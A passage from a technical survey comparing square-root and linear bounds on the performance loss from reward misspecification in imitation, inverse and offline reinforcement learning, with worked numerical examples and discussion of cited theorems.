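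Random stopping carries the idea over to discounted problems. Suppose that after each step the process ends with probability $1-\gamma$. The state and action at the final step then follow the occupancy measure, so the normalised value is the expected reward *at the final step*, a quantity with range $R$. Step $t$ takes place with probability $\gamma^t$, and KL divergences add up along a trajectory. The divergence between the two distributions of stopped trajectories is therefore

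$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big]=\frac{\varepsilon}{\tau(1-\gamma)}.$$

Applying Pinsker's inequality once, to whole trajectories, gives

$$J(r^\star,\pi_E)-J(r^\star,\hat\pi)\ \le\ R\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2\tau(1-\gamma)}}.$$

The effective horizon now appears under the square root. For $R=1$, $\tau=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, an error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.22 instead of 0.71, and an error of 0.00001 gives 0.022 instead of 0.07.

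| Regulariser and expert | Gap in normalised value, at most | Gap in return, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any $\eta$-strongly convex regulariser, any expert | $\frac{R}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{val}}}{2\eta}}$ | $\frac{R}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}{2\eta}}$ |
| Entropy, any expert | $R\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{val}}}{2\tau(1-\gamma)}}$ | $\frac{R}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}{2\tau}}$ |
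| Entropy, deterministic expert | $\frac{R\,\varepsilon_{\text{val}}}{\tau(1-\gamma)}$ | $\frac{R\,\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}{\tau(1-\gamma)}$ |

The improvement does not extend to the quadratic penalty. If it did, the gap for the chain would be at most 0.01, but the actual gap is 0.09. Squared distances lack the additive property of KL divergences, and they barely penalise a small probability of an action that the expert never takes.

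An example by Xu and colleagues shows that the new factor is the right one for entropy. From a starting state, one action leads to a state that gives reward 1 at every step, and the other leads to a state that gives reward −1 at every step. The expert chooses the first action with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.85, so the normalised gap is $0.1\gamma$. The two policies disagree only at the first step, so their average KL divergence is $0.011(1-\gamma)$. With $R=2$ the improved bound is about 0.148 for every $\gamma$, compared with a gap of about 0.1 when $\gamma$ is close to one.

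Xu and colleagues use this example to argue that the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in their bound on return is unavoidable. But their calculation compares the gap in return with the KL divergence, while their theorem uses its square root. Relative to the square root, the gap grows only as $1/(1-\gamma)^{3/2}$, the same power that the trajectory argument gives.

### What "horizon-free" means when the class is wrong

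Foster and colleagues describe their results as horizon-independent. They fix the range of the *total* reward in an episode and measure error over whole trajectories, using the squared Hellinger distance $\int(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2$. In those units, the improved bound has no separate horizon factor either. The factor under the root comes from converting an average error per step into an error per trajectory.

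Their theorem for random experts also gives a sharper bound than Pinsker's inequality. Its square-root term contains the variance that the expert's random choices add to the return. This variance is zero for a deterministic expert, and a separate theorem bounds the gap by four times the reward range times the squared distance, which is the same linear behaviour as in the chain.

For random experts, the square root cannot be removed in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with three states and two candidate policies in which any learner, with probability at least 1/8, loses an amount of order $\sigma/\sqrt n$ after $n$ demonstrations, where $\sigma^2$ is their bound on the variance. Maximum likelihood reduces the squared trajectory distance to order $1/n$ in this setting, so the loss scales with the square root of that squared distance.

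These theorems relate the distance between two policies to the difference in their values, and they hold for any pair of policies. The horizon-free guarantee for learning from data also requires the policy class to contain the expert. The experiments by Foster and colleagues meet this condition by design, since the imitator and expert share a network architecture. The imitator's loss did not grow with episode length on a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, but it did on a task of closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences.

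Without that assumption, the answer depends on the measure of misfit. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study imitation over $H$ steps when no policy in the class matches the expert. They construct a class whose best member has a squared Hellinger distance of at most $\alpha^2$ from the expert, while maximum likelihood selects a member whose squared distance is of order $H\alpha^2$. They prove that every method that minimises a sum of per-step losses can lose a factor of order $H$. A different estimator reduces the factor to a constant, but it requires a min-max optimisation that they consider impractical. Maximum likelihood avoids the factor of order $H$ if some member of the class is close to the expert in $\chi^2$-divergence, a stricter measure that can be infinite when the Hellinger distance is small.

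The value realizability error avoids the problem because it is a KL divergence when the regulariser is entropy. The inference game selects the reward whose policy has the smallest trajectory divergence from the expert, and the bound uses that same divergence, so it involves no other member of the class. A small Hellinger distance for some member is not enough to apply the bound, because the smallest KL divergence in the class may still be large.

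With finite data, the $1/n$ rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved for linear reward classes appears under the square root, so the bound on the loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ if the class fits the expert exactly. If the fit is not exact, the bound levels off at a constant times the square root of the misfit.

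## Square roots that come from squared losses

Squared error is the average of the squared errors in the reward, so taking its square root restores the original units. For example, a squared error of 0.0001 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.01. A bound on the gap that contains $\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}$ is therefore proportional to the root-mean-square error in the reward, although it looks like the bound from a strongly convex regulariser.

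### The coverage argument

Suppose a learner has a reward $\hat r$ with squared error $\varepsilon_2$ under a data distribution $\rho$, and trains $\hat\pi$ to maximise $J(\hat r,\pi)$ with no regulariser. For any comparison policy $\pi_c$, the gap splits into three differences:

$$\big[J(r^\star,\pi_c)-J(\hat r,\pi_c)\big]+\big[J(\hat r,\pi_c)-J(\hat r,\hat\pi)\big]+\big[J(\hat r,\hat\pi)-J(r^\star,\hat\pi)\big].$$

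The middle difference is at most zero, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for $\hat r$. Each of the others is the amount by which $\hat r$ misjudges a single policy. That amount is an average of $r^\star-\hat r$ over the states and actions the policy visits, whereas $\varepsilon_2$ is an average over the data. Weighting by the density ratio $\mu^\pi/\rho$ converts one average into the other, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the ratio from the misfit:

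$$|J(r^\star,\pi)-J(\hat r,\pi)|=\Big|\mathbb E_\rho\Big[\frac{\mu^\pi}{\rho}\,(r^\star-\hat r)\Big]\Big|\le\sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon_2},\qquad C(\pi)=\mathbb E_\rho\Big[\Big(\frac{\mu^\pi}{\rho}\Big)^2\Big].$$

The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is 1 if the policy visits states and actions exactly as often as the data do. It never exceeds the largest density ratio, because the ratio averages to one under $\rho$. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) uses the same fact to bound the variance of importance weights. Adding the two misjudgements gives

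$$J(r^\star,\pi_c)-J(r^\star,\hat\pi)\le\sqrt{C(\pi_c)\,\varepsilon_2}+\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)\,\varepsilon_2}.$$

If the squared error is 0.0001 and the coverage coefficient is 25 for both policies, each policy's value under $\hat r$ is off by at most $\sqrt{0.0025}=0.05$, so the gap is at most 0.1. If the typical misfit falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the squared error falls by a factor of 100 and the bound falls by a factor of 10, the same factor as the misfit.

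A one-state problem comes close to this bound. Actions A and B each make up 4% of the data, and the rest is a third action with a low reward that the learner estimates without error. The true rewards of A and B are 0.57 and 0.50. The learned reward is 0.535 for both, and the learner breaks the tie by choosing B. The squared error is $0.08\times0.035^2=0.000098$, the coverage coefficient of always playing A or always playing B is $1/0.04=25$, and the gap in true reward is 0.07. The bound is about 0.1 because it applies the whole squared error to each policy separately. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz once, to the difference of the two density ratios, gives the tighter bound $\sqrt{(C(\pi_c)+C(\hat\pi))\,\varepsilon_2}$, which is exactly 0.07 here.

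Neither version has a horizon factor when value is normalised. Each difference compares two rewards under the same policy, so the visited states are the same and a reward error at one step does not affect later steps.

The assumption that the data cover $\hat\pi$ is the difficult one. The learner chooses $\hat\pi$ after fitting $\hat r$, so the policy favours actions whose rewards $\hat r$ overestimates. If an action never occurs in the data, its learned reward can be arbitrarily wrong even when the squared error on the data is zero.

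A pessimistic learner can do without that assumption if it is given $\varepsilon_2$. It scores each policy by its lowest value under the rewards whose squared distance from $\hat r$ is at most $\varepsilon_2$, and picks the policy with the highest score. The true reward is one of these rewards, so the chosen policy's score is no higher than its true value. Any two of these rewards have a typical difference of at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}$, so the score of $\pi_c$ is at most $2\sqrt{C(\pi_c)\,\varepsilon_2}$ below its true value. The gap is therefore at most $2\sqrt{C(\pi_c)\,\varepsilon_2}$, whatever the coverage of $\hat\pi$.

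No algorithm can avoid this dependence in general. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study a one-step problem in which an algorithm picks a language model's response using an imperfect reward model. They measure the reward model's squared error on responses the language model generates. For any algorithm and any attainable coverage coefficient $C\ge16$, they construct a case with a gap of at least $\frac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon_2}$. This bound is 0.0125 with the numbers above. They also give a pessimistic method that matches the lower bound up to constants. Generating more responses and keeping the one with the highest learned reward eventually makes the result worse.

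### Bellman-consistent pessimism

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot try anything new. Many offline methods fit a long-run value function from a class $\mathcal F$ instead of a reward. They test a candidate $f$ for the value of policy $\pi$ with the Bellman operator,

$$(\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a)=r^\star(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[f(s',a')\big],$$

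where $s'$ is the next state and $\pi$ chooses $a'$. The Bellman error $f-\mathcal T^\pi f$ is zero everywhere only for the true value function $Q^\pi$.

*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows that any candidate value function $f$ is the exact value function of $\pi$ for some reward, and that this reward differs from the true one by the Bellman error $f-\mathcal T^\pi f$. A squared Bellman error is therefore a squared reward error, and the coverage argument applies to it unchanged.

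They define the error of the value class, $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$, by requiring that for every policy $\pi$ in a class $\Pi$

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\ \mathbb E_{\mu^{\pi'}}\big[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2\big]\le\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}.$$

The best candidate for each policy must have a small squared Bellman error under the occupancy measure of every policy in $\Pi$, including policies the data do not cover.

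For each policy, their algorithm keeps all candidates whose estimated squared Bellman error is below a threshold. It takes the lowest value that these candidates give the policy at the starting state, and returns the policy for which this value is highest. Because the data contain only one next state per transition, a naive squared loss also includes the randomness of that next state, by an amount that depends on the candidate $f$. The algorithm therefore subtracts the smallest loss that any function in $\mathcal F$ achieves in predicting the same target. This correction is accurate only if $\mathcal F$ nearly contains $\mathcal T^\pi f$ for every $f$ in $\mathcal F$, so the guarantee includes a second class error, the completeness error, which is also a squared average.

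The class error enters the proof through a lemma: the lowest value among the remaining candidates exceeds the policy's true return by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is because the threshold is loose enough to keep the best candidate $f_\pi$. Its estimate of the return is off by its average Bellman error under the policy's occupancy measure, divided by $1-\gamma$. That average is at most the root-mean-square Bellman error. No coverage coefficient appears because the definition of $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ already includes the policy's occupancy measure.

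In the final guarantee, if the data cover $\pi_c$ with coefficient $C$, the gap in return is at most

$$\frac{4\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_b}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_b$ is the largest average squared Bellman error that a remaining candidate can have on the data. The first term limits how much the remaining candidates disagree about $\pi_c$. A further term appears if $\pi_c$ visits state-action pairs outside the data. As with the pessimistic reward learner, the data need not cover the returned policy. Xie and colleagues measure coverage by the largest factor by which the average squared Bellman error can grow from the data to the state-action pairs $\pi_c$ visits. This factor is never more than the largest density ratio.

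Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ removes the horizon factor from both terms, but the constants are large. With unlimited data and no completeness error, the published threshold gives $\varepsilon_b=39\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$. For $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}=0.0001$ and $C=25$, the normalised bound is 1.27, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, a threshold of $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ would suffice and lower the bound to 0.22.

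Searching over all policies in this way is impractical, so the paper also gives a faster algorithm, which replaces the threshold with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the estimated squared Bellman error. Its guarantee has an additional term which, after normalisation and ignoring constants and coverage, is $(R\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal F})^{1/3}$, where rewards lie between 0 and $R$. The cube root comes from the choice of $\lambda$. A large $\lambda$ makes the value estimates less pessimistic, by up to $\lambda$ times the class error, while a small $\lambda$ allows candidates with squared Bellman errors of order $1/\lambda$. In terms of the typical misfit $\delta=\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}}$, the term is $R^{1/3}\delta^{2/3}$, so it shrinks more slowly than $\delta$.

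### PRO-RL: a penalty on density ratios

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, obtain a square root from curvature. Their algorithm, PRO-RL, learns the density ratio $\omega=\mu/\rho$ between the occupancy measure of a good policy and the data. It maximises

$$\mathbb E_\rho[\omega\,r^\star]-\alpha\,\mathbb E_\rho[f(\omega)],$$

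where $f$ is now a penalty function with strong convexity constant $m$, and $\alpha$ is its weight. The ratio must also describe an occupancy measure that some policy can produce. A Lagrange multiplier $v(s)$ for each state enforces this constraint and plays the role of a value function. The learner chooses $\omega$ and $v$ from two classes in a max-min game, then multiplies the data-collecting policy's action probabilities by $\omega$ and rescales them to get its own policy.

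The penalty makes the solution unique. In the paper's example without the penalty, two actions in the starting state are equally good, but one leads to a state missing from the data, where the learner would have to guess which of two actions gives a reward. The objective is the same for both starting actions even with unlimited data, so the learner may choose the one that forces it to guess.

When the classes do not contain the exact solution $(\omega_\alpha,v_\alpha)$ of the penalised problem, the paper measures the misfit by averages of absolute differences. Let $\varepsilon_\omega$ be the smallest average of $|\omega-\omega_\alpha|$ over the data, and let $\varepsilon_v$ be the smallest sum of three averages of $|v-v_\alpha|$, over starting states, data states and the states that follow them. A weighted sum converts them into an error in the objective:

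$$\varepsilon_{\text{app}}=(B+1)\,\varepsilon_v+(B_e+\alpha L)\,\varepsilon_\omega,\qquad B_e=\frac{(1+\gamma)(\alpha L+1)}{1-\gamma}+1,$$

where $B$ is the largest density ratio in the class and $L$ is the steepest slope of $f$ up to that ratio. For rewards between 0 and 1, the approximate-realizability theorem then bounds the normalised gap to the best policy for the penalised problem, $\pi_\alpha$. Without the sampling term,

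$$J(r^\star,\pi_\alpha)-J(r^\star,\hat\pi)\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2(\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\varepsilon_{\text{app}})}{\alpha m}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the optimisation error. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\alpha m=0.1$ and a total error of 0.0001, the bound is 0.89. A total error of 0.000001 lowers it to 0.089.

The proof shows that the objective value of the learned ratio $\hat\omega$ at $v_\alpha$ is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ below the best value there. The penalty makes this shortfall at least $\frac{\alpha m}{2}\,\mathbb E_\rho[(\hat\omega-\omega_\alpha)^2]$, so the root-mean-square error in the ratio is at most the square root in the theorem. The average 1-norm distance between the two policies is at most twice that error, and the performance difference lemma gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

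The square root in the bound comes entirely from curvature, since the class errors are not squared. If the paper had defined them as average squared differences, converting them into absolute differences would have required another square root, and the bound would have contained a fourth root.

The dependence on $1-\gamma$ is also stronger than the factor in front alone would give, because $B_e$ under the root grows as $1/(1-\gamma)$. The loss in normalised value from an error in the density ratio therefore scales as $1/(1-\gamma)^{3/2}$.

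Sampling error also indicates where the root comes from. In Xie and colleagues' main theorem, the squared error from $n$ samples is of order $1/n$, so the loss is of order $1/\sqrt n$. In PRO-RL, the error in the objective is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so taking the root gives a loss of order $n^{-1/4}$. Zhan and colleagues also analyse the algorithm with $\alpha=0$, under the much stronger assumption that the data cover the states every policy visits and that the optimal policy visits each state in the data often enough. The loss from sampling is then of order $1/\sqrt n$.

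The penalty also changes which policy is optimal, so $\pi_\alpha$ is not optimal for the true reward alone. Compared with the unpenalised optimum, the bound gains a term proportional to $\alpha$, while the square-root term shrinks only as $1/\sqrt\alpha$. The best $\alpha$ is of order $(\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\varepsilon_{\text{app}})^{1/3}$, and the remaining loss is of the same order.

### A test of units

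The rescaling from the workshop example also shows the units of the error in a published bound. If multiplying all rewards and any temperature or penalty weight by ten makes the error grow tenfold, the error is in reward units, like the gap. If the error grows a hundredfold, it is in squared reward units, and replacing it with $\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the typical misfit, shows whether a fractional power remains.

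| Guarantee | Growth of the error | Power of the error in reward units |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage argument | ×100 | 1 |
| Xie and colleagues, main theorem | ×100 | 1 |
| Xie and colleagues, faster algorithm | ×100 | 2/3 |
| PRO-RL, against the penalised optimum | ×10 | 1/2 |
| PRO-RL, against the unpenalised optimum | ×10 | 1/3 |
| Strongly convex regulariser, value realizability error | ×10 | 1/2 |

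*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* bounds the squared Bellman error by a quantity of order $1/n$, then takes the square root of both sides to state the same guarantee for the typical error. Some papers, such as *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), use reward units from the start by measuring misfit as a maximum distance between functions.

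A paper may also scale its rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and leave their range, $R$, out of the formula. In the PRO-RL bound, for instance, the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$ stands for $2R/(1-\gamma)$. Without $R$, the right-hand side appears not to grow when the rewards do.

The value realizability error and the reward error can have the same units, but they measure different things. In the earlier one-state problem with true rewards 0.2 apart, the gap scaled with the square root of the value realizability error, and the test does not remove that square root. But the gap was linear in the reward error. When the gap fell about tenfold, the error in the learned reward difference also fell tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.002.

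## The linear view: the loss is proportional to the reward error

The square-root bound measures misfit through the expert's behaviour. Sometimes we know more directly that a learned reward is close to the true reward at every state and action. A classical argument then bounds the loss by twice the reward error. This bound doesn't depend on the temperature or, when value is normalised, on the horizon.

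### A reward that is nearly right everywhere

Suppose $\hat r$ differs from $r^\star$ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state and action, and $\hat\pi$ maximises $J(\hat r,\pi)$ with no regulariser. Normalised value is a weighted average of rewards, so replacing one reward by the other changes the value of any policy by at most $\varepsilon$. For any comparison policy $\pi_c$,

$$J(r^\star,\pi_c)\ \le\ J(\hat r,\pi_c)+\varepsilon\ \le\ J(\hat r,\hat\pi)+\varepsilon\ \le\ J(r^\star,\hat\pi)+2\varepsilon .$$

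The gap is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$, or $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ when measured in return. Unlike the squared-error bounds, this bound has no coverage coefficient, because the error is small even where there are no data.

Two actions in a single state are enough to attain the bound. Let the true rewards be 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, and let the learned reward be 0.5 for both, so that $\varepsilon=0.05$. A learner that breaks the tie in favour of B loses 0.1, or $2\varepsilon$, at every step. With $\gamma=0.9$, its return is 4.5 instead of 5.5. A better tie-breaking rule would not help, because raising B's learned reward slightly makes B the unique optimum.

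Control theorists use the same argument for errors in the whole model. Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning from Data, and Sample Complexity*, split the loss into two differences. The first is between the learned policy's values under the approximate and true models, and the second is between the two models' optimal values. Under regularity conditions, their discounted bound is linear in the cost error and in the Wasserstein distance between the transition laws (how far probability must move to turn one into the other). If the transitions are correct, only the cost error remains in the bound.

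The factor 2 sometimes overstates the loss. Adding a constant or potential shaping to a reward does not change how policies compare, so we can measure $\varepsilon$ after adding whichever of these terms bring $\hat r$ closest to $r^\star$. The class containing only $r^\star+0.3$ then has an error of zero.

This argument suggests that the square-root bound is loose. If the expert is optimal for $r^\star$ with the entropy bonus, the same chain of inequalities gives $\varepsilon_{\text{val}}\le2\varepsilon_\infty$. Substituting this into the entropy version of the square-root bound gives $R\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty/(\tau(1-\gamma))}$. With $R=1$, $\tau=0.1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a reward error of 0.01, this bound is 1, the largest possible loss. The direct bound is 0.02 for an unregularised learner that has found the nearby reward. If the learner keeps the entropy bonus, the middle step of the chain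 adds at most $\tau\log|\mathcal A|$, which is 0.07 for two actions.

### Matching the expert on every reward in the class

In inverse reinforcement learning, many rewards explain the same behaviour, so the learner usually cannot tell whether it has found the one close to the true reward. Apprenticeship learning avoids this problem by looking for a policy that does about as well as the expert under *every* reward in the class.

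Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take rewards that are weighted sums of $k$ features, $r_w=\langle w,\phi\rangle$. The return of a policy is then $\langle w,\sigma^\pi\rangle$, where $\sigma^\pi$ lists its discounted feature totals. If these totals lie within Euclidean distance $\alpha$ of the expert's, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|\langle w,\sigma^\pi-\sigma^{\pi_E}\rangle|\ \le\ \|w\|_2\,\|\sigma^\pi-\sigma^{\pi_E}\|_2\ \le\ \alpha$$

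for every weight vector of length at most one. The learner never has to identify the true weights.

Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It first finds the reward under which the expert beats all the policies listed so far by the widest margin. It then computes an optimal policy for that reward and adds it to the list. Once the margin is at most $\alpha$, some random mixture of the listed policies has feature totals within $\alpha$ of the expert's. Running the mixture means drawing one policy at the start and following it throughout.

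If the true reward is $r_w$ plus a residual, the residual changes each policy's normalised value by at most the residual's largest absolute value. The match holds for all weights, so we can choose the weights that minimise the residual. The loss is then at most $2\varepsilon_\infty$ plus the matching error. Abbeel and Ng state this as a "graceful degradation of performance" of order $\varepsilon_\infty$, without the constant or the horizon factor.

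Syed and Schapire obtain the term $2\varepsilon_\infty$ explicitly, and their learner can also beat the expert. They require non-negative weights that sum to one, which amounts to knowing which features are good and which are bad. The learner then chooses the policy with the largest advantage over the expert under the least favourable weights. This advantage, called the value of the game, is never negative, and the guarantee improves by that amount. In a driving simulation, they used an expert who drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced the expert's 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second, while Syed and Schapire's method produced no collisions or departures. If the features include the negative of each feature, the value of the game is zero and the learner only imitates the expert.

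*Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) gives the same guarantee in normalised costs. If the true cost is in the class, the apprentice's true cost exceeds the expert's by at most $\beta^*$, the value of the game, which is never positive because the apprentice could copy the expert.

None of these guarantees assumes that the expert is close to optimal under any reward, whereas the square-root bound is useless when the expert is far from optimal under every reward in the class.

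### The saddle point with an entropy bonus

The linear guarantee extends to the entropy-regularised game. Write $L(r,\pi)=J_\tau(r,\pi)-J_\tau(r,\pi_E)$ for the bracket in the game, and $\bar{\mathcal H}(\pi)=\sum_s\nu^\pi(s)\,\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))$ for the average entropy of a policy. If the reward class is convex, closed and bounded, the game has a saddle point $(\hat r,\hat\pi)$, at which neither player can gain by changing alone:

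$$L(\hat r,\pi)\ \le\ L(\hat r,\hat\pi)\ \le\ L(r,\hat\pi)\qquad\text{for all }\pi\text{ and all }r\in\mathcal R.$$

The middle term is the value realizability error. Writing out the second inequality and moving the entropies to one side gives, for every reward in the class,

$$J(r,\pi_E)-J(r,\hat\pi)\ \le\ \tau\big[\bar{\mathcal H}(\hat\pi)-\bar{\mathcal H}(\pi_E)\big]-\varepsilon_{\text{val}} .$$

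Now apply this to the member of the class nearest to $r^\star$. Exchanging that member for $r^\star$ changes each of the two values by at most $\varepsilon_\infty$. Dropping the last term, which only helps,

$$J(r^\star,\pi_E)-J(r^\star,\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2\varepsilon_\infty+\tau\big[\bar{\mathcal H}(\hat\pi)-\bar{\mathcal H}(\pi_E)\big]\ \le\ 2\varepsilon_\infty+\tau\log|\mathcal A| .$$

The derivation never compares the two policies action by action, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) also observe. When the test reward is in the class, the game controls the gap directly, and the learner's trajectories don't have to resemble the expert's.

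The entropy term can reflect an actual loss in performance. Suppose there is one state with 1,000 actions, one with reward 0.5 and the rest with reward 0. The class contains only the true reward, and the expert always plays the good action. At $\tau=0.1$ the learner plays it only 13% of the time, because the entropy bonus is larger when probability is spread over the other 999. The gap is 0.44 even though the reward error is zero, and the bound $\tau\log1000$ is 0.69. Halving the temperature reduces the gap to 0.02.

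Often, though, the entropy term cancels. If the class is linear and the best weights are strictly inside the allowed set, the reward player can move them in any direction. No such move can help at a saddle point, so the learner and the expert have equal values under every reward in the class. The gap is then at most $2\varepsilon_\infty$, and the value realizability error equals $\tau$ times the learner's extra entropy. This happens in the workshop with the speed-only class, where the learner's entropy bonus is 0.345 and the operator's is 0.330. The difference is the same 0.015 as before.

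The linear bound requires a convex reward class. Suppose the expert plays two actions equally often and the class contains only the rewards $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. At $\tau=0.1$, either reward gives a learner that almost always plays one action. If the true reward is the other member of the class, the learner earns almost nothing while the expert earns 0.5. The reward error is zero and the learner has less entropy than the expert, so the linear bound would wrongly rule out any loss. Adding the mixtures of the two rewards fixes this, because the reward player then chooses $(0.5,0.5)$ and the learner plays both actions equally often. A class of neural networks with fixed architecture is generally not convex, so the linear bound does not automatically apply to it.

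The reward must also be an exact solution of the game. In the workshop, stopping at $w=0$ leaves an optimisation error of only 0.0015, but the learner runs the machines fast 50% of the time and the operator 53.8%. If the reward for running fast is always 1, the learner's loss is 0.038. Stopping at $w=0.038$, halfway to the solution, cuts the optimisation error to a quarter but the loss only to a half. The loss of a policy trained on an approximate reward can therefore be of the order of the square root of the optimisation error. Syed and Schapire's algorithm avoids this because it returns a mixture of the policies from all rounds, and its guarantee depends linearly on the errors from approximate planning.

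### When each bound is smaller

The linear bound holds for any expert, but it is small only if the true reward lies near the class. The square-root bound holds for every true reward with range $R$, but it is small only if the expert is nearly optimal for some reward in the class.

The workshop example includes a case of each. Both cases have the same operator and speed-only class, so play converges to $w\approx0.076$ in both. The first case keeps the original true reward. In the second, the true reward for running fast is 1 on either machine, and the operator holds back for her own reasons.

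| True reward | Distance from the class | Linear bound | Square-root bound | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast running pays on a new machine only | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.034 |
| Fast running pays on either machine | 0 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 |

The linear column uses the cancellation of the entropy term, and the square-root column uses the entropy version with the horizon under the root. $\varepsilon_{\text{val}}$ depends only on behaviour, so the square-root bound is the same in both rows. In the second row, only the frequency of fast running matters, and the learner matches the operator's frequency, so the linear bound is better. In the first row, the timing of the operator's fast running matters, and no reward in the class can express it.

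One can also use both facts at once. Split the true reward into the nearest member of the class and a residual. The saddle point takes care of the member, and the residual has a range of at most $2\varepsilon_\infty$, which can replace $R$ in the square-root bound. For a linear class with the best weights away from the edge,

$$J(r^\star,\pi_E)-J(r^\star,\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2\varepsilon_\infty\,\min\Big\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{val}}}{2\tau(1-\gamma)}}\Big\}.$$

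For example, when $\varepsilon_\infty=0.05$, $\varepsilon_{\text{val}}=0.0005$, $\tau=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the linear bound is 0.1, the square-root bound with $R=1$ is 0.16, and the combined bound is 0.016. In the first row of the table, the combined bound is 0.39, which is no improvement, because the residual there has the same range as the reward.

### Inferred costs in continuous spaces

Robots and vehicles have continuous states and actions, and solving a reinforcement learning problem after each reward update is expensive there. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, instead infer a cost $c$ with a linear program, together with a function $u$ that stands in for the optimal value function. The program works with the slack

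$$c(x,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[u(x')]-u(x),$$

where $x'$ is the next state. If $u$ is the optimal value function for $c$, the slack is zero for optimal actions and never negative. The program relaxes both conditions by the same $\varepsilon$. The slack may add up to at most $\varepsilon$ along the expert's discounted path, and it must be at least $-\varepsilon$ everywhere.

They prove that these conditions hold for some $u$ exactly when the expert's total discounted cost is within $\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}\varepsilon$ of the optimum. In one direction, the discounted slack is at least $-\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ for an optimal policy for $c$ and at most $\varepsilon$ for the expert, so their costs differ by at most $\varepsilon + \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. In normalised value this bound is $(2-\gamma)\varepsilon$, which is $1.1\varepsilon$ for $\gamma=0.9$, compared with the classical $2\varepsilon$.

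The program searches for $c$ and $u$ among weighted sums of given basis functions. If the expert is optimal for a true cost $c^\star$ with value function $u^\star$, the smallest attainable $\varepsilon$ is at most a constant times the distance of $c^\star$ from the cost class plus the distance of $u^\star$ from the value class. The bound is linear in both distances, but these distances are larger than sup-norm distances because they also include the steepest slope of the error.

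The constant grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ when the limit on the weights is large. Converting $\varepsilon$ into the expert's suboptimality in return multiplies this by another $1/(1-\gamma)$. The total is $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ in return and $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in normalised value, while the sup-norm bound has no horizon factor in normalised value. The distances are multiplied by about 2,600 if $\gamma=0.9$, the basis functions have size at most 1, states and actions together have two dimensions, and the transitions have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

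This result bounds how suboptimal the expert is under the *inferred* cost, which is a realizability error without the entropy bonus. It does not bound the true loss of a policy trained on that cost. Kamoutsi and colleagues also bound the trained policy's loss, with the same factor $\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}\varepsilon$, but they take the smallest loss over all costs for which the expert is optimal. These include the zero cost, under which every policy has zero loss, so the proposition does not bound the policy's loss under the cost the expert was actually minimising. They add a normalisation constraint to the program to exclude constant costs, but they do not apply it to the set of costs in this proposition.

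### Errors in a value function

Q-learning methods approximate the optimal long-run value $Q^\star(s,a)$ instead of the reward. Suppose a problem has $H$ steps and the learned estimate $\hat Q$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^\star$ everywhere. In each state, the action with the highest $\hat Q$ is then at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best action, assuming optimal play afterwards. By the performance difference lemma, these losses add up over the steps, so the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest $\hat Q$, loses at most $2\varepsilon H$ in total reward.

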